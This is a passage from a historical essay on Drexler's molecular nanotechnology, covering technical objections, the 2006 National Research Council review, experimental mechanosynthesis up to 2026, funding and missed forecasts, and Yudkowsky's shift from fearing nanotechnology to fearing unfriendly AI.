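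Jones's first objection was that the gears and bearings might not keep their shape. Designers had used software that assumes a part is stable if every atom has the right number of bonds and no bond is bent too far. But atoms at a surface often rearrange, and a very small part is nearly all surface. Freitas and Merkle replied that most tiny diamond crystals keep their structure if other atoms cap their surfaces properly. Jones cited simulations in which capped diamond particles 1.2 and 1.4 nanometres wide rearranged anyway, even at low temperature. He thought the answer would depend on each part's size and shape, so someone would have to check each one.

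Jones accepted Drexler's method for calculating how much an arm shakes from heat, but he pointed out that whatever holds the arm will shake too. With Drexler's stiffness of 10 newtons per metre, a miss by one bond length is about 600 billion times less likely than a direct hit. If that stiffness covers only the arm, and its support is just as flexible, the combined stiffness is 5 newtons per metre and a miss is only about 800,000 times less likely. The error rate is very sensitive to small changes in stiffness, and Jones wanted simulations of whole machines with realistic supports.

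He also expected friction to be worse than Drexler had estimated. Where he could compare them, simulations of sliding diamond surfaces gave much higher friction than the estimates in *Nanosystems*. The heat from this friction could make unstable parts rearrange. Freitas and Merkle replied that hard surfaces slide past each other with almost no friction when their atoms do not line up, and that experiments had confirmed this. Jones agreed that the effect was real but doubted that it would be as strong in small, flexible parts as in solid blocks. The friction estimate is at least one suggested flaw in Drexler's analysis, although the Foresight Institute once stated that nobody had suggested any.

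Two more of the challenges were about parts that Drexler had only sketched. One was the electric motor that would drive his machines. It depends on electrons jumping across a tiny gap, and the current changes so steeply with the gap's width that vibration could be a serious problem. The other was the device that would let raw materials into the factory and keep out every molecule of water and oxygen. Cells have pumps that select molecules, but these make mistakes that a cell can tolerate. Freitas and Merkle said that the machinery would sit inside sealed housings. Jones answered that a computer chip can be completely sealed because only electrical signals go in and out, whereas a nanomachine has to exchange molecules with its surroundings.

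The last challenge was to find a way to build the first assemblers. Freitas wanted to do mechanosynthesis directly with scanning microscopes. Drexler still preferred his two-stage route through proteins. Jones could not see how anyone would get from soft machines in water to hard, dry ones, because the two need incompatible surroundings and follow opposite design principles.

Freitas and Merkle called these problems research challenges rather than showstoppers, and Jones replied that this was a matter of opinion until the work had started. Smalley had claimed that the machines were physically impossible, but Jones wrote that none of his own objections proved this. In the Physics World article, he said that Drexler's approach did not fundamentally contradict any physical law, though he thought it was the approach least likely to produce results.

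### The 2006 review

In a 2003 law, the US Congress asked for a study of whether "molecular self-assembly" could be used in manufacturing. The National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, published its findings in *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), a chapter of a longer review. In self-assembly, parts drift in a fluid until they fit together, as the proteins of a ribosome do. This is not what Drexler had proposed, so the committee also considered machines that build complex products with molecular precision.

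The committee found that self-assembly can make materials and moderately complex devices. Errors become a problem in anything more complex because simple self-assembly cannot correct them. If each part has a 0.1 percent chance of going in wrongly, an object with ten parts comes out right 99 percent of the time, one with 1,000 parts 37 percent of the time, and one with 10,000 parts about once in 22,000 attempts. Manufacturers limit errors by restricting how parts can move and by removing bad components before the next stage. Mechanosynthesis would restrict movement much more than self-assembly does.

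The committee wrote that Drexler's arguments used accepted scientific knowledge, and it did not find his machines impossible. It compared his work with Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on space rockets and with modern studies of space elevators. By then rockets had reached space, but nobody had built a space elevator. Building large objects with Drexler's machines would require very few errors, very high speed and almost no wasted energy. Drexler had given reasons to think all three were attainable, but the committee had trouble judging them because nobody had demonstrated many of the key ideas in a laboratory. It concluded that the error rates, speeds and efficiencies such systems could eventually reach "cannot be reliably predicted at this time", and that the best route to them was equally unpredictable.

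In *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing*, the Foresight Institute quoted a passage that makes the same point about reliability and adds that experiments to support any prediction did not seem to exist. The tools were missing too. A computer model can show that a structure would be stable once built, but not how to build it.

The chapter gives one rough date, but it is for chip making, not assemblers. If the smallest details chip makers could print kept halving in size every five years, they would reach the size of atoms in about 40 years, around 2046. The committee warned that many unpredictable things could change this. Reaching that scale would let chip makers pattern surfaces very finely, which is much less than a general-purpose assembler would do.

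### Single atoms and single bonds

By 2006 researchers had carried out some of the basic steps, though only a few atoms at a time. In 1999 Wilson Ho and H. J. Lee used the tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope to pick up a molecule of carbon monoxide and bond it to an iron atom on a silver surface, then added a second molecule to the same atom. They worked at 13 kelvin, or −260 °C, to keep the molecules from drifting away.

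A year later Saw-Wai Hla and colleagues made a molecule of biphenyl, two joined rings of carbon, from two smaller molecules. They carried out every step with the microscope tip, at 20 kelvin. Jones thought Smalley's argument would have ruled out just this kind of reaction. He added that electrons from the tip had helped drive the reaction, so pushing the molecules together had not been enough.

In 2003, Noriaki Oyabu and colleagues pressed the tip of an atomic force microscope against a silicon surface at 78 kelvin and removed one chosen silicon atom. They also put a single atom back into such a gap. This was mechanosynthesis in the strict sense, because mechanical force alone, without electricity, broke and made the bonds.

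Other researchers had found a way to place atoms that stayed put at room temperature. In the 1990s Joseph Lyding's group at the University of Illinois covered silicon with a single layer of hydrogen and used current from a microscope tip to remove chosen hydrogen atoms. The bare spots then reacted with other chemicals while the rest of the surface did not. An Australian group used this method to put single phosphorus atoms at chosen places in a silicon crystal, relying on ordinary chemistry rather than the tip to deliver each atom.

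Drexler's preferred route, through soft machines in liquid, also advanced, and AI-assisted protein design has since added to that progress. In 2013 David Leigh's group at the University of Manchester described a molecular ring that moves along a thread, picks up three amino acids in order and joins them into a chain. Each bond took about 12 hours, whereas a ribosome makes 15 to 20 per second. The group ran about 10^18 of the machines at once to make a few milligrams of product. The order of the amino acids is built into the thread, so the machine cannot follow new instructions.

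DNA offers better control over position. In *Placing molecules with Bohr-radius resolution using DNA origami* (2016), Funke and Dietz described a hinge made of folded DNA that holds two molecules a chosen distance apart. They could set the average distance anywhere from 1.5 to 9 nanometres, in steps as small as 0.04 nanometres, which is less than the width of an atom. But the hinge was so flexible that the actual distance varied by about half a nanometre either way, roughly three times the length of a carbon bond. The hinge may be precise enough to bring together two molecules that react only with each other, but it is too flexible to choose between neighbouring atoms on a surface, which is why Drexler wanted stiffer machines.

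### Turning the microscope upside down

The most advanced mechanosynthesis so far comes from CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa. Freitas and Merkle co-wrote its main papers and, according to *Mechanosynthesis*, an overview published by Biostasis, also contributed to the ideas behind them. The company wanted to solve a problem with the metal tips used in earlier work, which end in an unknown arrangement of atoms, so one tip may behave differently from the next.

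Its solution, introduced in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (2026), is to swap the tip and the sample. The researchers scatter tall molecules over a flat piece of silicon and replace the sharp tip with a flat-ended silicon chip. The molecules, which are all chemically identical, become the tips. They produce an image of the chip above them and can add atoms to it or remove them.

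The molecule in most of the experiments is a small cage of atoms standing on three legs. A germanium atom at the top of the cage holds a pair of carbon atoms, with an iodine atom as a cap. To place the carbon pair, the researchers go through these steps:

1. They remove the cap with a voltage, which leaves the carbon pair highly reactive.
2. They move the chip until the target is directly above the molecule, and switch the voltage off.
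3. They lower the chip and raise it again, going 0.05 nanometres deeper each time, until a new image shows that something has changed.
4. They move the chip over an unused molecule and take a clearer image of the result.

Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, tried this on bare silicon. The carbon pair bonds to a silicon atom on the chip, and when the chip moves away, one of the bonds has to break. The carbon-germanium bond has a calculated strength of 5.213 electronvolts and the new carbon-silicon bond 5.184, so it is hard to predict which will break first. The silicon atom may also come off the chip. The three bonds holding it there have a combined strength of at least 6.5 electronvolts, but each is much weaker than either of the carbon bonds, and they can break one after another. The carbon stayed on the chip in 107 of 197 attempts, or 54 percent.

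This is the sticky fingers problem in a real experiment, and the researchers dealt with it by redesigning the tool. They shortened its legs and replaced the germanium atom with carbon, which holds the pair more tightly, at 5.488 electronvolts. The new tool never left its carbon behind. It pulled silicon off the chip in all 63 attempts at 4 kelvin and all 100 at 77 kelvin, though 163 successes are still compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 2 percent. The researchers also used it to remove about ten atoms in sequence. Some attempts dislodged a second silicon atom, which stayed loose on the surface until the researchers removed it separately.

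In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (2026), Cowie, Deimert and colleagues kept the original tool but prepared the surface, covering the silicon with hydrogen and removing two hydrogen atoms wherever they wanted to place a pair of carbon atoms. This raised the success rate from 54 to 93 percent. Drexler had told Smalley that engineers could change the conditions around a reaction that went wrong, and that approach worked here. The team placed nine pairs, or 18 carbon atoms, in the shape of an X. They also added a second pair on top of one already placed, making a chain of four carbon atoms.

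| Operation | Temperature | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place a carbon pair on bare silicon | 4 K | 107 of 197 | 54% |
| Place a carbon pair on a prepared site | 4 K | 184 of 197 | 93% |
| Place a second pair beside the first | 4 K | 71 of 73 | 97% |
| Extend one pair to a four-carbon chain | 4 K | 45 of 49 | 92% |
| Extend the neighbouring pair as well | 4 K | 27 of 32 | 84% |
| Remove silicon with the redesigned tool | 4 K | 63 of 63 | 100% |
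| Remove silicon with the redesigned tool | 77 K | 100 of 100 | 100% |

One of the more common mistakes was pulling a hydrogen atom off the surface, which happened in 9 of the 351 attempts on prepared silicon. The finished patterns lasted for days or weeks at 4 kelvin.

Both papers are preprints from the company that developed the method. The researchers identified most of the products by comparing microscope images with simulated ones, and Blue and colleagues acknowledge that the images alone cannot show exactly how the carbon atoms are bonded. Their work supports Jones's first objection. After they removed silicon atoms from neighbouring rows, the remaining atoms sometimes moved and paired up in a new place, and in those cases a designer who expected every atom to stay put would have got the wrong structure.

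### How far this is from a replicator

Drexler's replicator would have about a billion atoms. The largest carbon pattern in these experiments has 18, fewer than the 35 xenon atoms in Eigler's "IBM" of 1990. The xenon atoms only rest on a surface, whereas the carbon atoms are strongly bonded to their surface and to each other, so comparing the counts alone is misleading. In the past 36 years, researchers have become much better at making bonds but have not made larger objects.

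Mistakes are a bigger obstacle than size. Building a billion-atom machine two atoms at a time takes 500 million placements. To have an even chance of making no mistakes, the error rate would have to be about one in 700 million. The error rate for placing a carbon pair on a prepared site is about one in 15. At that rate, the chance of completing nine placements in a row is 54 percent, and the chance of completing 100 is about one in 900. A machine with spare parts could tolerate some errors, and removing loose silicon atoms is a first step towards correcting them. Even so, the error rate would probably have to fall by several orders of magnitude.

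The work is also slow, because the researchers take a new image each time they lower the chip a little further. If each placement took ten minutes, which is only a guess, 500 million of them would take about 9,500 years, compared with 17 minutes for Drexler's replicator. Automation and many chips in parallel would help. But each molecule delivers its carbon only once, so every placement needs a fresh one, and a factory would need some way to reload them.

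Most of the experiments took place at 4 kelvin, where an arm vibrates about a ninth as much as at room temperature. The silicon removal at 77 kelvin is more encouraging, since an arm there vibrates half as much as at room temperature. In the comments on another of Jones's posts, *Coming soon (or not)*, the transhumanist writer Michael Anissimov argued that a factory could pay for itself even if it needed a high vacuum and liquid helium, as long as it ran almost without human labour. Jones could not think of a commercial process that needed both, and said that processes needing either were very expensive. Anissimov may be right about a factory that can build more factories, but a microscope that places carbon atoms in pairs would need to make a very valuable product to justify the cost.

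These are reasons to think that nobody can build an assembler yet, but they do not show that one is impossible. Living cells prove that molecular machines can copy themselves, so the open question is whether hard, dry machines can too. Smalley claimed that pushing molecules together would mostly cause the wrong reaction, but this is false for at least a few reactions with the right tool and surface.

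His other claim, that the list of reliable reactions would be very short, has been right so far. The company's researchers can remove hydrogen, remove silicon, place a pair of carbon atoms and extend a pair into a chain. In 2025 they also described a tool that carries a single carbon atom with two hydrogens attached, according to *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry* (2025), a post on the blog Somewhereville. Freitas and Merkle calculated in 2008 that nine kinds of tool could build diamond structures and more of the same tools. The three main ones would remove a hydrogen atom, add one, and place a pair of carbon atoms. The company has done the first and third on silicon. Its chemists still make the tools by ordinary methods, whereas a self-copying assembler would have to make its own.

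## Funding, institutions and the missed dates, 2000 to 2026

Drexler expected an assembler in 2015, but in 2026 the researchers in Ottawa are still placing carbon atoms two at a time. The United States has spent more than $40 billion on the National Nanotechnology Initiative, but hardly any of it went to machines of the kind Drexler proposed. His supporters blame the missed dates on this lack of funding. They are partly right, but the work was already behind schedule when the programme began.

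### What the National Nanotechnology Initiative bought

Governments were paying for nanotechnology long before the United States had a policy on it. *A Policy Framework for Developing a National Nanotechnology Program* (Smith, 1998) put worldwide spending at more than a billion dollars a year. Most researchers worked on small problems within their own disciplines, and their results fitted together mostly by coincidence. The RAND Corporation, the Defense Department and the National Academy of Sciences wanted more coordination. Others preferred things as they were, because nobody knew which approach would work and a central programme might back the wrong one.

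The White House launched the US nanotechnology initiative in 2000. *The National Nanotechnology Initiative*, Lane and Kalil's account of its creation, traces the idea to Feynman's 1959 lecture. Lane and Kalil wanted more money for nanoscale research as part of a larger effort to reverse cuts in the physical sciences and engineering. A programme with that aim needed a definition of nanotechnology broad enough to cover the work of many kinds of scientist.

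The definition covers understanding and controlling matter at scales of about 1 to 100 nanometres. A diamond particle 100 nanometres wide contains about 90 million atoms, and it can qualify even if nobody chose where any of them went. In his 2004 paper *Nanotechnology: From Feynman to Funding*, Drexler complained that the funding coalition behind this broad definition had obscured Feynman's idea.

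Drexler was right about the effect, but he did not coin the word "nanotechnology". According to MIT Technology Review's *Moses of the Nanoworld* (1999), the Japanese researcher Norio Taniguchi coined it in 1974 for machining to within a micrometre. The Foresight Institute was already defending Drexler's meaning in November 1987, after a British trade journal used the word for products with dimensions or tolerances of 0.1 to 100 nanometres.

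The National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President's 2026 Budget* (2026) puts total funding since 2001 at nearly $47 billion, including the 2026 request. Federal agencies spent $2.25 billion in 2024, about a third of it through the National Institutes of Health, and an estimated $2.12 billion in 2025. The president requested $1.45 billion for 2026. The request would cut nanotechnology funding at the National Science Foundation by two thirds, from $404 million to $131 million, and increase it for the military.

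The money has produced many useful things. The Council lists 28 examples from the hundreds of small-business topics that agencies funded in 2023, including anti-fog coatings for spacesuit helmets, handheld sensors for *Salmonella*, greenhouse glass that improves crop yields, and tiny fat particles that slowly release a drug against opioid overdoses. None of the 28 is a machine for placing molecules. Agencies in the initiative also funded Omar Yaghi, who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for crystals with regular holes that can store and separate gases. Chemists have made more than 100,000 kinds of these crystals without an assembler, by choosing the structure in advance and letting the parts assemble themselves.

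### The study that Congress dropped

In 2003 Drexler's proposal nearly got an official assessment. The House Committee on Science, in its report on the *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003* (2003), recommended a bill that ordered a "study on molecular manufacturing" within three years. The reviewers would have had to describe the state of the technology, identify the main barriers, review relevant research and try to reach a consensus on whether molecular manufacturing was feasible. If it was, they would have had to estimate when it might be possible on a commercial scale and recommend a research agenda. The House passed the bill on 7 May by 405 votes to 19, according to the NIH's page on the act.

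The final law, the *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003), required much less. Congress had changed the subject of the study to "molecular self-assembly" and removed the timeframe and the research agenda. The law took effect on 3 December, two days after the date of the magazine issue that carried the Drexler-Smalley debate.

The act still ordered a study of whether the responsible development of nanotechnology required standards or guidelines, including for self-replicating machines, their release into nature, and defences. It also required the programme to consider the possible use of nanotechnology in developing AI "which exceeds human capacity". It did not order a study of whether or when anyone could build self-replicating machines.

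Christine Peterson, Foresight's president, told Nanotechnology Now that "entrenched interests" had deleted the original study. According to *Let the Nanotech Wars Begin*, an article on a Foresight website, the initiative considered Drexler's ideas "too far out" even for a feasibility study. Both accounts are sympathetic to Drexler. Comparing the two texts confirms that somebody changed the wording, but not who did it or why.

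The new wording probably did little harm by itself. The National Research Council still examined Drexler's machines in 2006, and a committee told to name a date would probably have found them just as hard to predict.

The lack of money afterwards mattered more. The act authorised nearly $3.7 billion for five agencies from 2005 to 2008 but set nothing aside for molecular manufacturing. An essay in The New Atlantis later complained that no federal research money had gone to Drexler's kind of nanotechnology, not even for the exploratory experiments the Council had called for. Bills to renew the act failed in three later Congresses, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative*, although the wider programme kept its funding.

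### Efforts outside the programme

Some private money did go towards an assembler. James Von Ehr, who had made his career in software, founded Zyvex to build one. He also helped fund a $250,000 prize for the first team to build both a nanoscale robot arm and a nanoscale computing device. The Foresight Institute established the prize in 1996, and nobody had won it twenty years later.

Zyvex turned to making tools instead. It sold probes for handling tiny samples inside electron microscopes. Its successor, Zyvex Labs, sells equipment for removing chosen hydrogen atoms from silicon, using the method Lyding's group developed in the 1990s. This equipment can help researchers make experimental quantum devices, but it cannot build a copy of itself.

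By 2005 Foresight had decided that its main problem was the lack of a clear path from existing laboratory work to advanced machines. It spent two years on a roadmap with the Waitt Family Foundation and Battelle, a large research organisation. Sun Microsystems, where Joy had been chief scientist when he proposed giving up the technology, also provided a grant. Several dozen people from several dozen organisations took part, and three national laboratories hosted the meetings. The roadmap came to 198 pages, with another 210 pages of working group proceedings.

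The route was close to the one Drexler had published in 1981, but started with DNA as well as proteins. Later machines would progress from chains of molecules to sheets and solid objects, and from self-assembly to mechanical construction, until engineers could build a desktop factory. Foresight called the remaining distance a "daunting implementation gap".

The roadmap appeared in October 2007. In 1992, Drexler had told Gore that large-scale applications within fifteen years would not be surprising. Hall had predicted the assembler and the nanocomputer for 2010. That year, as Foresight's president, he told its conference that nanotechnology was "shaping up differently" from the neat vision of 1989. In August 2015, the year Drexler had given in his own forecast, he gave a talk on how to get started. In *Integrated nanosystems for directed assembly of diverse atomically precise building blocks*,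 Drexler (2015) proposed devices that would position molecular building blocks under program control, so that researchers could run experiments quickly and find applications along the way.

Drexler gave the 2015 talk at a US Department of Energy workshop, so official hostility had weakened by then. As early as 2008, a British public research council gave Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, a five-year grant to try out mechanosynthesis. He was testing proposals by Freitas and Merkle, who worked with a loose network of researchers called the Nanofactory Collaboration.

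In September 2023 the Foresight Institute held a two-day workshop in San Francisco to compare overall designs for molecular manufacturing. The first proposal in the institute's *Molecular Manufacturing Architectures Report* (2023) is a molecular printer that would either place molecular blocks mechanically or activate chosen reaction sites on a surface. More than thirty years after *Nanosystems*, the participants were still discussing which machine to build first. As of 2026, the most advanced published work comes from a single company, CBN Nano Technologies.

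### The 1995 dates and the outcome

All five of the dates that *Wired* published for an assembler have now passed, along with two of the five for a nanocomputer.

| Forecaster | Assembler | Years overdue in 2026 | Nanocomputer | Years overdue in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smalley | 2000 | 26 | 2100 | not yet due |
| Birge | 2005 | 21 | 2040 | not yet due |
| Hall | 2010 | 16 | 2010 | 16 |
| Drexler | 2015 | 11 | 2017 | 9 |
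| Brenner | 2025 | 1 | 2040 | not yet due |

This assessment counts only a general-purpose assembler as a success. Smalley's forecast may have been right by his own definition. If he meant a microscope tip that can join chosen molecules, Hla and colleagues used one to make biphenyl in 2000, exactly on time. But fears that nanotechnology would consume the biosphere were not about that kind of device.

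Whether the nanocomputer dates were missed also depends on how "nanocomputer" is defined. Chip makers now put billions of very small transistors on a chip, but each transistor is still much larger than a typical molecule.

Yudkowsky did worse than Brenner because he was more confident. His 95 percent range for nanotechnology ended in 2020, and the normal distribution used earlier to represent his forecast gave about a one in a thousand chance that it would not arrive by 2026. The period in Joy's forecast, "quite likely within the next 20 years", also ended in 2020. According to a Foresight Institute news page, the investor Steve Jurvetson proposed the "digital control of matter" in 2003 as a national goal for 2025, which has also passed.

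Most of the forecasts that have not yet been proved wrong are vague. Drexler's 1991 book allowed for ten, fifty or a hundred years. The Congressional Research Service (2003) reported that large-scale practical applications of nanotechnology were 10 to 30 years away, or between 2013 and 2033. Its forecast covered the whole field, though, and some of those applications are already on sale.

### Dates without a model of research

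Experts disagreed widely about the dates, and the expected arrival kept moving back, as one would expect if the dates rested on no model of how research progresses. Drexler had more or less admitted to Gore that they didn't. The five experts of 1995 gave assembler dates up to 25 years apart. Drexler's usual answer in 1992 was fifteen years, but in 1995 his date was twenty years away. Joy was thinking of twenty years in 2000, and Jurvetson's goal was 22 years away in 2003. Yudkowsky, by contrast, moved his date earlier.

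Every forecast date for the assembler was too early. A lack of good evidence does not explain this, because random errors would have made some of the dates too late. Drexler's fifteen-year estimate suggests one reason for the bias, since it included no time for failure.

A technology can be feasible and still miss a date of this kind by decades. Suppose the work consisted of three five-year stages. If each stage had a 70 percent chance of finishing on time, the chance that all three would was 34 percent. If each stage took twice as long as planned, the large-scale applications would have arrived in 2022, and if each took three times as long, they would arrive in 2037.

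This is the best explanation of why the forecasts were wrong, but it does not explain why so few people tried to build the machines. Without a serious attempt, even carefully chosen dates would have been missed.

### Nothing to sell along the way

Drexler hoped that sales of useful products would pay for each stage of development. This worked well for chip makers, who used the income from each generation of chips to develop a smaller one. But every stage must produce both what customers want and what the next stage needs. When the two differ, a company will make what its customers want. Companies would then be likely to make fast progress on the parts that have markets of their own and very little on the machine that would connect them.

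Drug companies and other industries want new proteins, so protein design became a large field, but few of its researchers have tried to build a robot arm from proteins. Zyvex set out to make an assembler but ended up making instruments it could sell. The National Science and Technology Council counts more than $2.7 billion in federal nanotechnology awards to small businesses since 2004, made through programmes meant for projects with commercial potential.

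One of the first products Drexler suggested did arrive. Companies now sell machines that read a strand of DNA as it passes through a protein pore. They improve the pores because their customers want cheaper and more accurate sequencing, and those customers have no use for a machine with a hundred moving parts that can build other machines.

Reliable mechanosynthesis also needed atomically exact tips, but making those tips itself required precise construction. The Ottawa researchers got around this by having chemists make the tips in bulk, which meant years of work before they could place a single atom.

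Governments can pay for work that has no customers, as they have done for decades with fusion research and large telescopes. The lack of a market therefore explains companies' choices much better than it explains those of the National Nanotechnology Initiative.

### The chemists who stayed away

If most chemists thought the design could not work, we would expect skilled people to have avoided it even when they were interested in nanotechnology generally. Foresight's own conference in November 1998 fits this well. According to MIT Technology Review, about 300 people registered, including more than 120 from universities and government laboratories, and a Nobel laureate gave the main address. Attendees discussed carbon nanotubes, molecular wires and the motors inside living cells, but hardly any of the experimenters believed in tiny mechanical factories. Whitesides thought enthusiasm for most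 of Drexler's ideas had, if anything, declined as scientists learned more about making things at that scale.

Drexler's other interests were a distraction that some of the scientists wanted to leave behind. He advised Alcor, which freezes people after death in the hope of reviving them, and in his conference speech he called the absence of freezing from American health care a "national disgrace". Merkle said that computer scientists were comfortable with self-replicating assemblers, but that convincing many chemists and physicists would take time.

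Experts who doubt an idea can delay it even if they are wrong, because they review grant applications and advise students on what to work on. The dispute over feasibility therefore had practical effects long before experiments could settle it. Even the Research Council's cautious verdict of 2006 was far from enough to persuade a young chemist to spend a career on Drexler's machines.

This explanation also implies that good experiments should attract more people to the field. The most striking results date from 2026, so it is too early to tell whether they have.

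### Was the field shut out?

Drexler and his supporters think the exclusion was political. Drexler returned to the argument in his 2013 book *Radical Abundance*, and Hall made a similar one in *Where Is My Flying Car?*. According to the Foresight Institute's *Is the Revolution Real?*, none of the two dozen presentations at the initiative's 2003 conference discussed molecular nanotechnology, and the federal money allocated directly to it "was nil". Foresight argued that Smalley, the initiative's leading scientific spokesman, attacked the idea because he feared that public worry about dangerous replicators would threaten a programme that also paid for his research.

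The lack of money is well documented, and a small share of the budget would have made a large difference. The $47 billion averages about $1.8 billion a year over 26 budget years. One percent of that, $18 million a year, would have paid for 60 researchers if each cost $300,000. This is still far less than the biotechnology-sized support that Gore had asked Drexler to imagine. That support never came, so nobody tested the forecast under the conditions it assumed.

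The work was already behind schedule before 2000, so the initiative cannot have started the delay. Under Drexler's 1992 timetable, researchers could plausibly have been making machines with a hundred moving parts by 1997. Nobody was close, and that year the Los Angeles Times reported that practical applications "remain scarce". Drexler told the 1998 conference that he had never been turned down for a federal grant because "I haven't applied for any". Lack of money may well have slowed the early work too, but that shortage was due to ordinary neglect, since the programme that supposedly excluded him did not yet exist.

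Political motives are also hard to separate from honest disbelief. Officials who thought assemblers were science fiction would have refused to fund them even if they had no programme to protect. Foresight's *A brief history of nanotechnology* summarises the historian Patrick McCray's account as a conflict with mainstream science's funding priorities and its focus on near-term applications. Such a conflict could arise without any deliberate effort to block the research. Zyvex is weak evidence that a lack of public funding was not the only obstacle, because it had private money and an owner who believed in assemblers, and it still did not build one. But a large public programme might have managed what one company could not.

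Fear probably did play some part. The Foresight Institute itself said that grey goo had made many scientists unwilling to take Drexler seriously, because they did not want to be blamed for dangers they considered impossible. If so, the warnings in *Engines of Creation* helped to delay the technology they described. Bostrom had recommended slowing dangerous technologies on purpose, and the quarrel between Drexler and Smalley over research grants may have done a little of this by accident, giving AI more time to arrive first, as Yudkowsky had wanted.

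## How concern moved from nanotechnology to AI

By the time the first dates forecast for nanotechnology had passed, Yudkowsky no longer wanted AI to arrive as soon as possible. Between about 2000 and 2003, he came to believe that a superintelligence would not be good by default, so the machine he had planned as a rescue now seemed to him the main danger. This was about ten years before modern neural networks began to attract much attention. Other people shifted their concern to AI later, partly for different reasons.

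### The rescue becomes the danger

Yudkowsky's enthusiasm for technology first weakened because of nanotechnology. In *Raised in Technophilia*, Yudkowsky (2008) recalled that some of his fellow enthusiasts argued in 1997 or 1998 that defence against nanotechnology weapons would be easy, because nothing could get through walls of diamond. He answered that nuclear weapons could, and that attack had held the advantage over defence since 1945. During this argument he first noticed that all intelligent life from Earth might die out.

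He already planned to build an AI as fast as he could, and now he had a new reason to do so, because he wanted AI to arrive before nanotechnology. In 2008 he thought he should have been suspicious that the new reason led to the same plan. He had just discovered that he had overlooked human extinction, yet he did not recheck his other conclusions. He was already predicting an early superintelligence in his 1996 message, which supports this account.

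He did not yet worry much about what an AI would want. His reasoning was a kind of wager:

- If some things really are better than others, a superintelligence will be clever enough to find out which, and will act on what it finds.
- If nothing is better than anything else, a world in which an AI kills everyone is no worse than any other.

Building the AI therefore looked right in either case. But the first half of the argument holds only if a mind that knows what is good will want to do it. An AI could understand human morality perfectly and still pursue a different goal, such as making paperclips. The second half also fails, because people can care about staying alive whether or not moral facts exist.

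When Yudkowsky admitted his mistake in the 2004 message, he traced it to his childhood. His parents and other people kept telling him that intelligence had nothing to do with morality or emotional maturity. He thought this was false of humans, got used to arguing against it, and later overestimated the link between intelligence and morality in machines.

Yudkowsky changed his mind in stages. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) describes the design features that would make an AI benevolent, so by then he thought engineers would have to build benevolence in. He still wanted to build AI quickly. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he wrote that even after accepting that nanotechnology could wipe out humanity, he had believed the Singularity was "invulnerable". He had thought that if people survived long enough to create a superintelligence, it would be too intelligent to go wrong. He knew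 that Friendly AI was a problem, but he could not really imagine failing to solve it.

In late 2002 he went back to the AI designs he had proposed in 1997 and worked out what they would have done, so far as they were coherent enough to do anything. He concluded that the risk he had wanted to take would have killed him. He had no code that could have done it, but he had intended to write some. He decided to stop until he knew how to build an AI safely, although he would lose respect among researchers who wanted to see working programs.

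### A different deadline

Stopping made no sense under Yudkowsky's old argument, because every year without a superintelligence gave nanotechnology another chance to arrive first. In the formula from the 1999 debate, the chance of survival was *ap* + (1 − *a*)*q*, where *a* is the chance that AI arrives first, *p* is the chance of surviving if it does, and *q* is the chance of surviving if nanotechnology arrives first. In 1999 he thought *q* was close to zero and *p* was between 10 and 60 percent, so increasing *a* would greatly improve the chance of survival. By the end of 2002 he thought *p* was also close to zero, at least for any AI he knew how to build.

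Suppose *p* is 2 percent for a hurried AI. Speeding up AI enough to raise *a* from 19 to 59 percent, as in the earlier estimate, then improves the chance of survival by only 0.8 percentage points. Slower research that leaves *a* at 19 percent but raises *p* to 30 percent improves it by 5.3 points. Yudkowsky did not do this calculation, but it explains how he could still fear nanotechnology while no longer seeing it as a reason to start programming.

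Yudkowsky had a new reason to worry about time, because cheaper computing would make it easier for careless programmers to build an AI. In a message of 9 December 2002, which a reader quoted in the comments on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he said that he would like to see research on making people more intelligent. He thought it would need at least $100 million a year, which nobody was offering, and meanwhile "Moore's Law goes on ticking". Two years later he said that someone had to build a Friendly AI before someone else built a self-improving program without safeguards. He thought the program without safeguards would be hard to build, but easier than a Friendly AI.

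Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010, objected to Yudkowsky's 2008 essay that making AI safe would probably take longer than making it powerful, so a careful team was unlikely to finish first. Another reader replied that there was no point in getting to a disaster faster. Yudkowsky had written in the essay that he used to make Legg's argument for speed himself. He suspected that AI researchers could easily imagine losing to a rival but had trouble imagining that they might make a fatal mistake.

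The nanotechnology deadline had become less urgent for people who still accepted it. In 2000 Yudkowsky had put nanotechnology ten years away. According to a talk published in 2007 by Self-Aware Systems, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro's company, people had come to expect both self-improving AI and productive nanotechnology by 2030. If the two have the same expected date and similar uncertainty, AI has about an even chance of coming first without any help.

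Readers of Yudkowsky's essay on his early technophilia still disagreed about whether nanotechnology or AI was more dangerous. One recalled thinking in the late 1990s that nanotechnology had roughly even odds of causing a doomsday. Another expected AI to arrive first, because a mind needs far fewer kinds of components than a body. A third thought that people would respond to a nanotechnology accident with strict regulation, but that a superintelligence might seem helpful until it was too powerful to stop.

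### A tie in 2008

In July 2008 the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research group at Oxford, held a conference on disasters that could kill very large numbers of people. The Oxford Martin School's *Conference* (2008) describes the speakers as leading experts on different risks and says they covered topics from comets and pandemics to nanotechnology. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports the participants' best guesses about what might happen before 2100. The table gives the median answers for five of the eight kinds of disaster it covered.

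| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Single biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Single biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |

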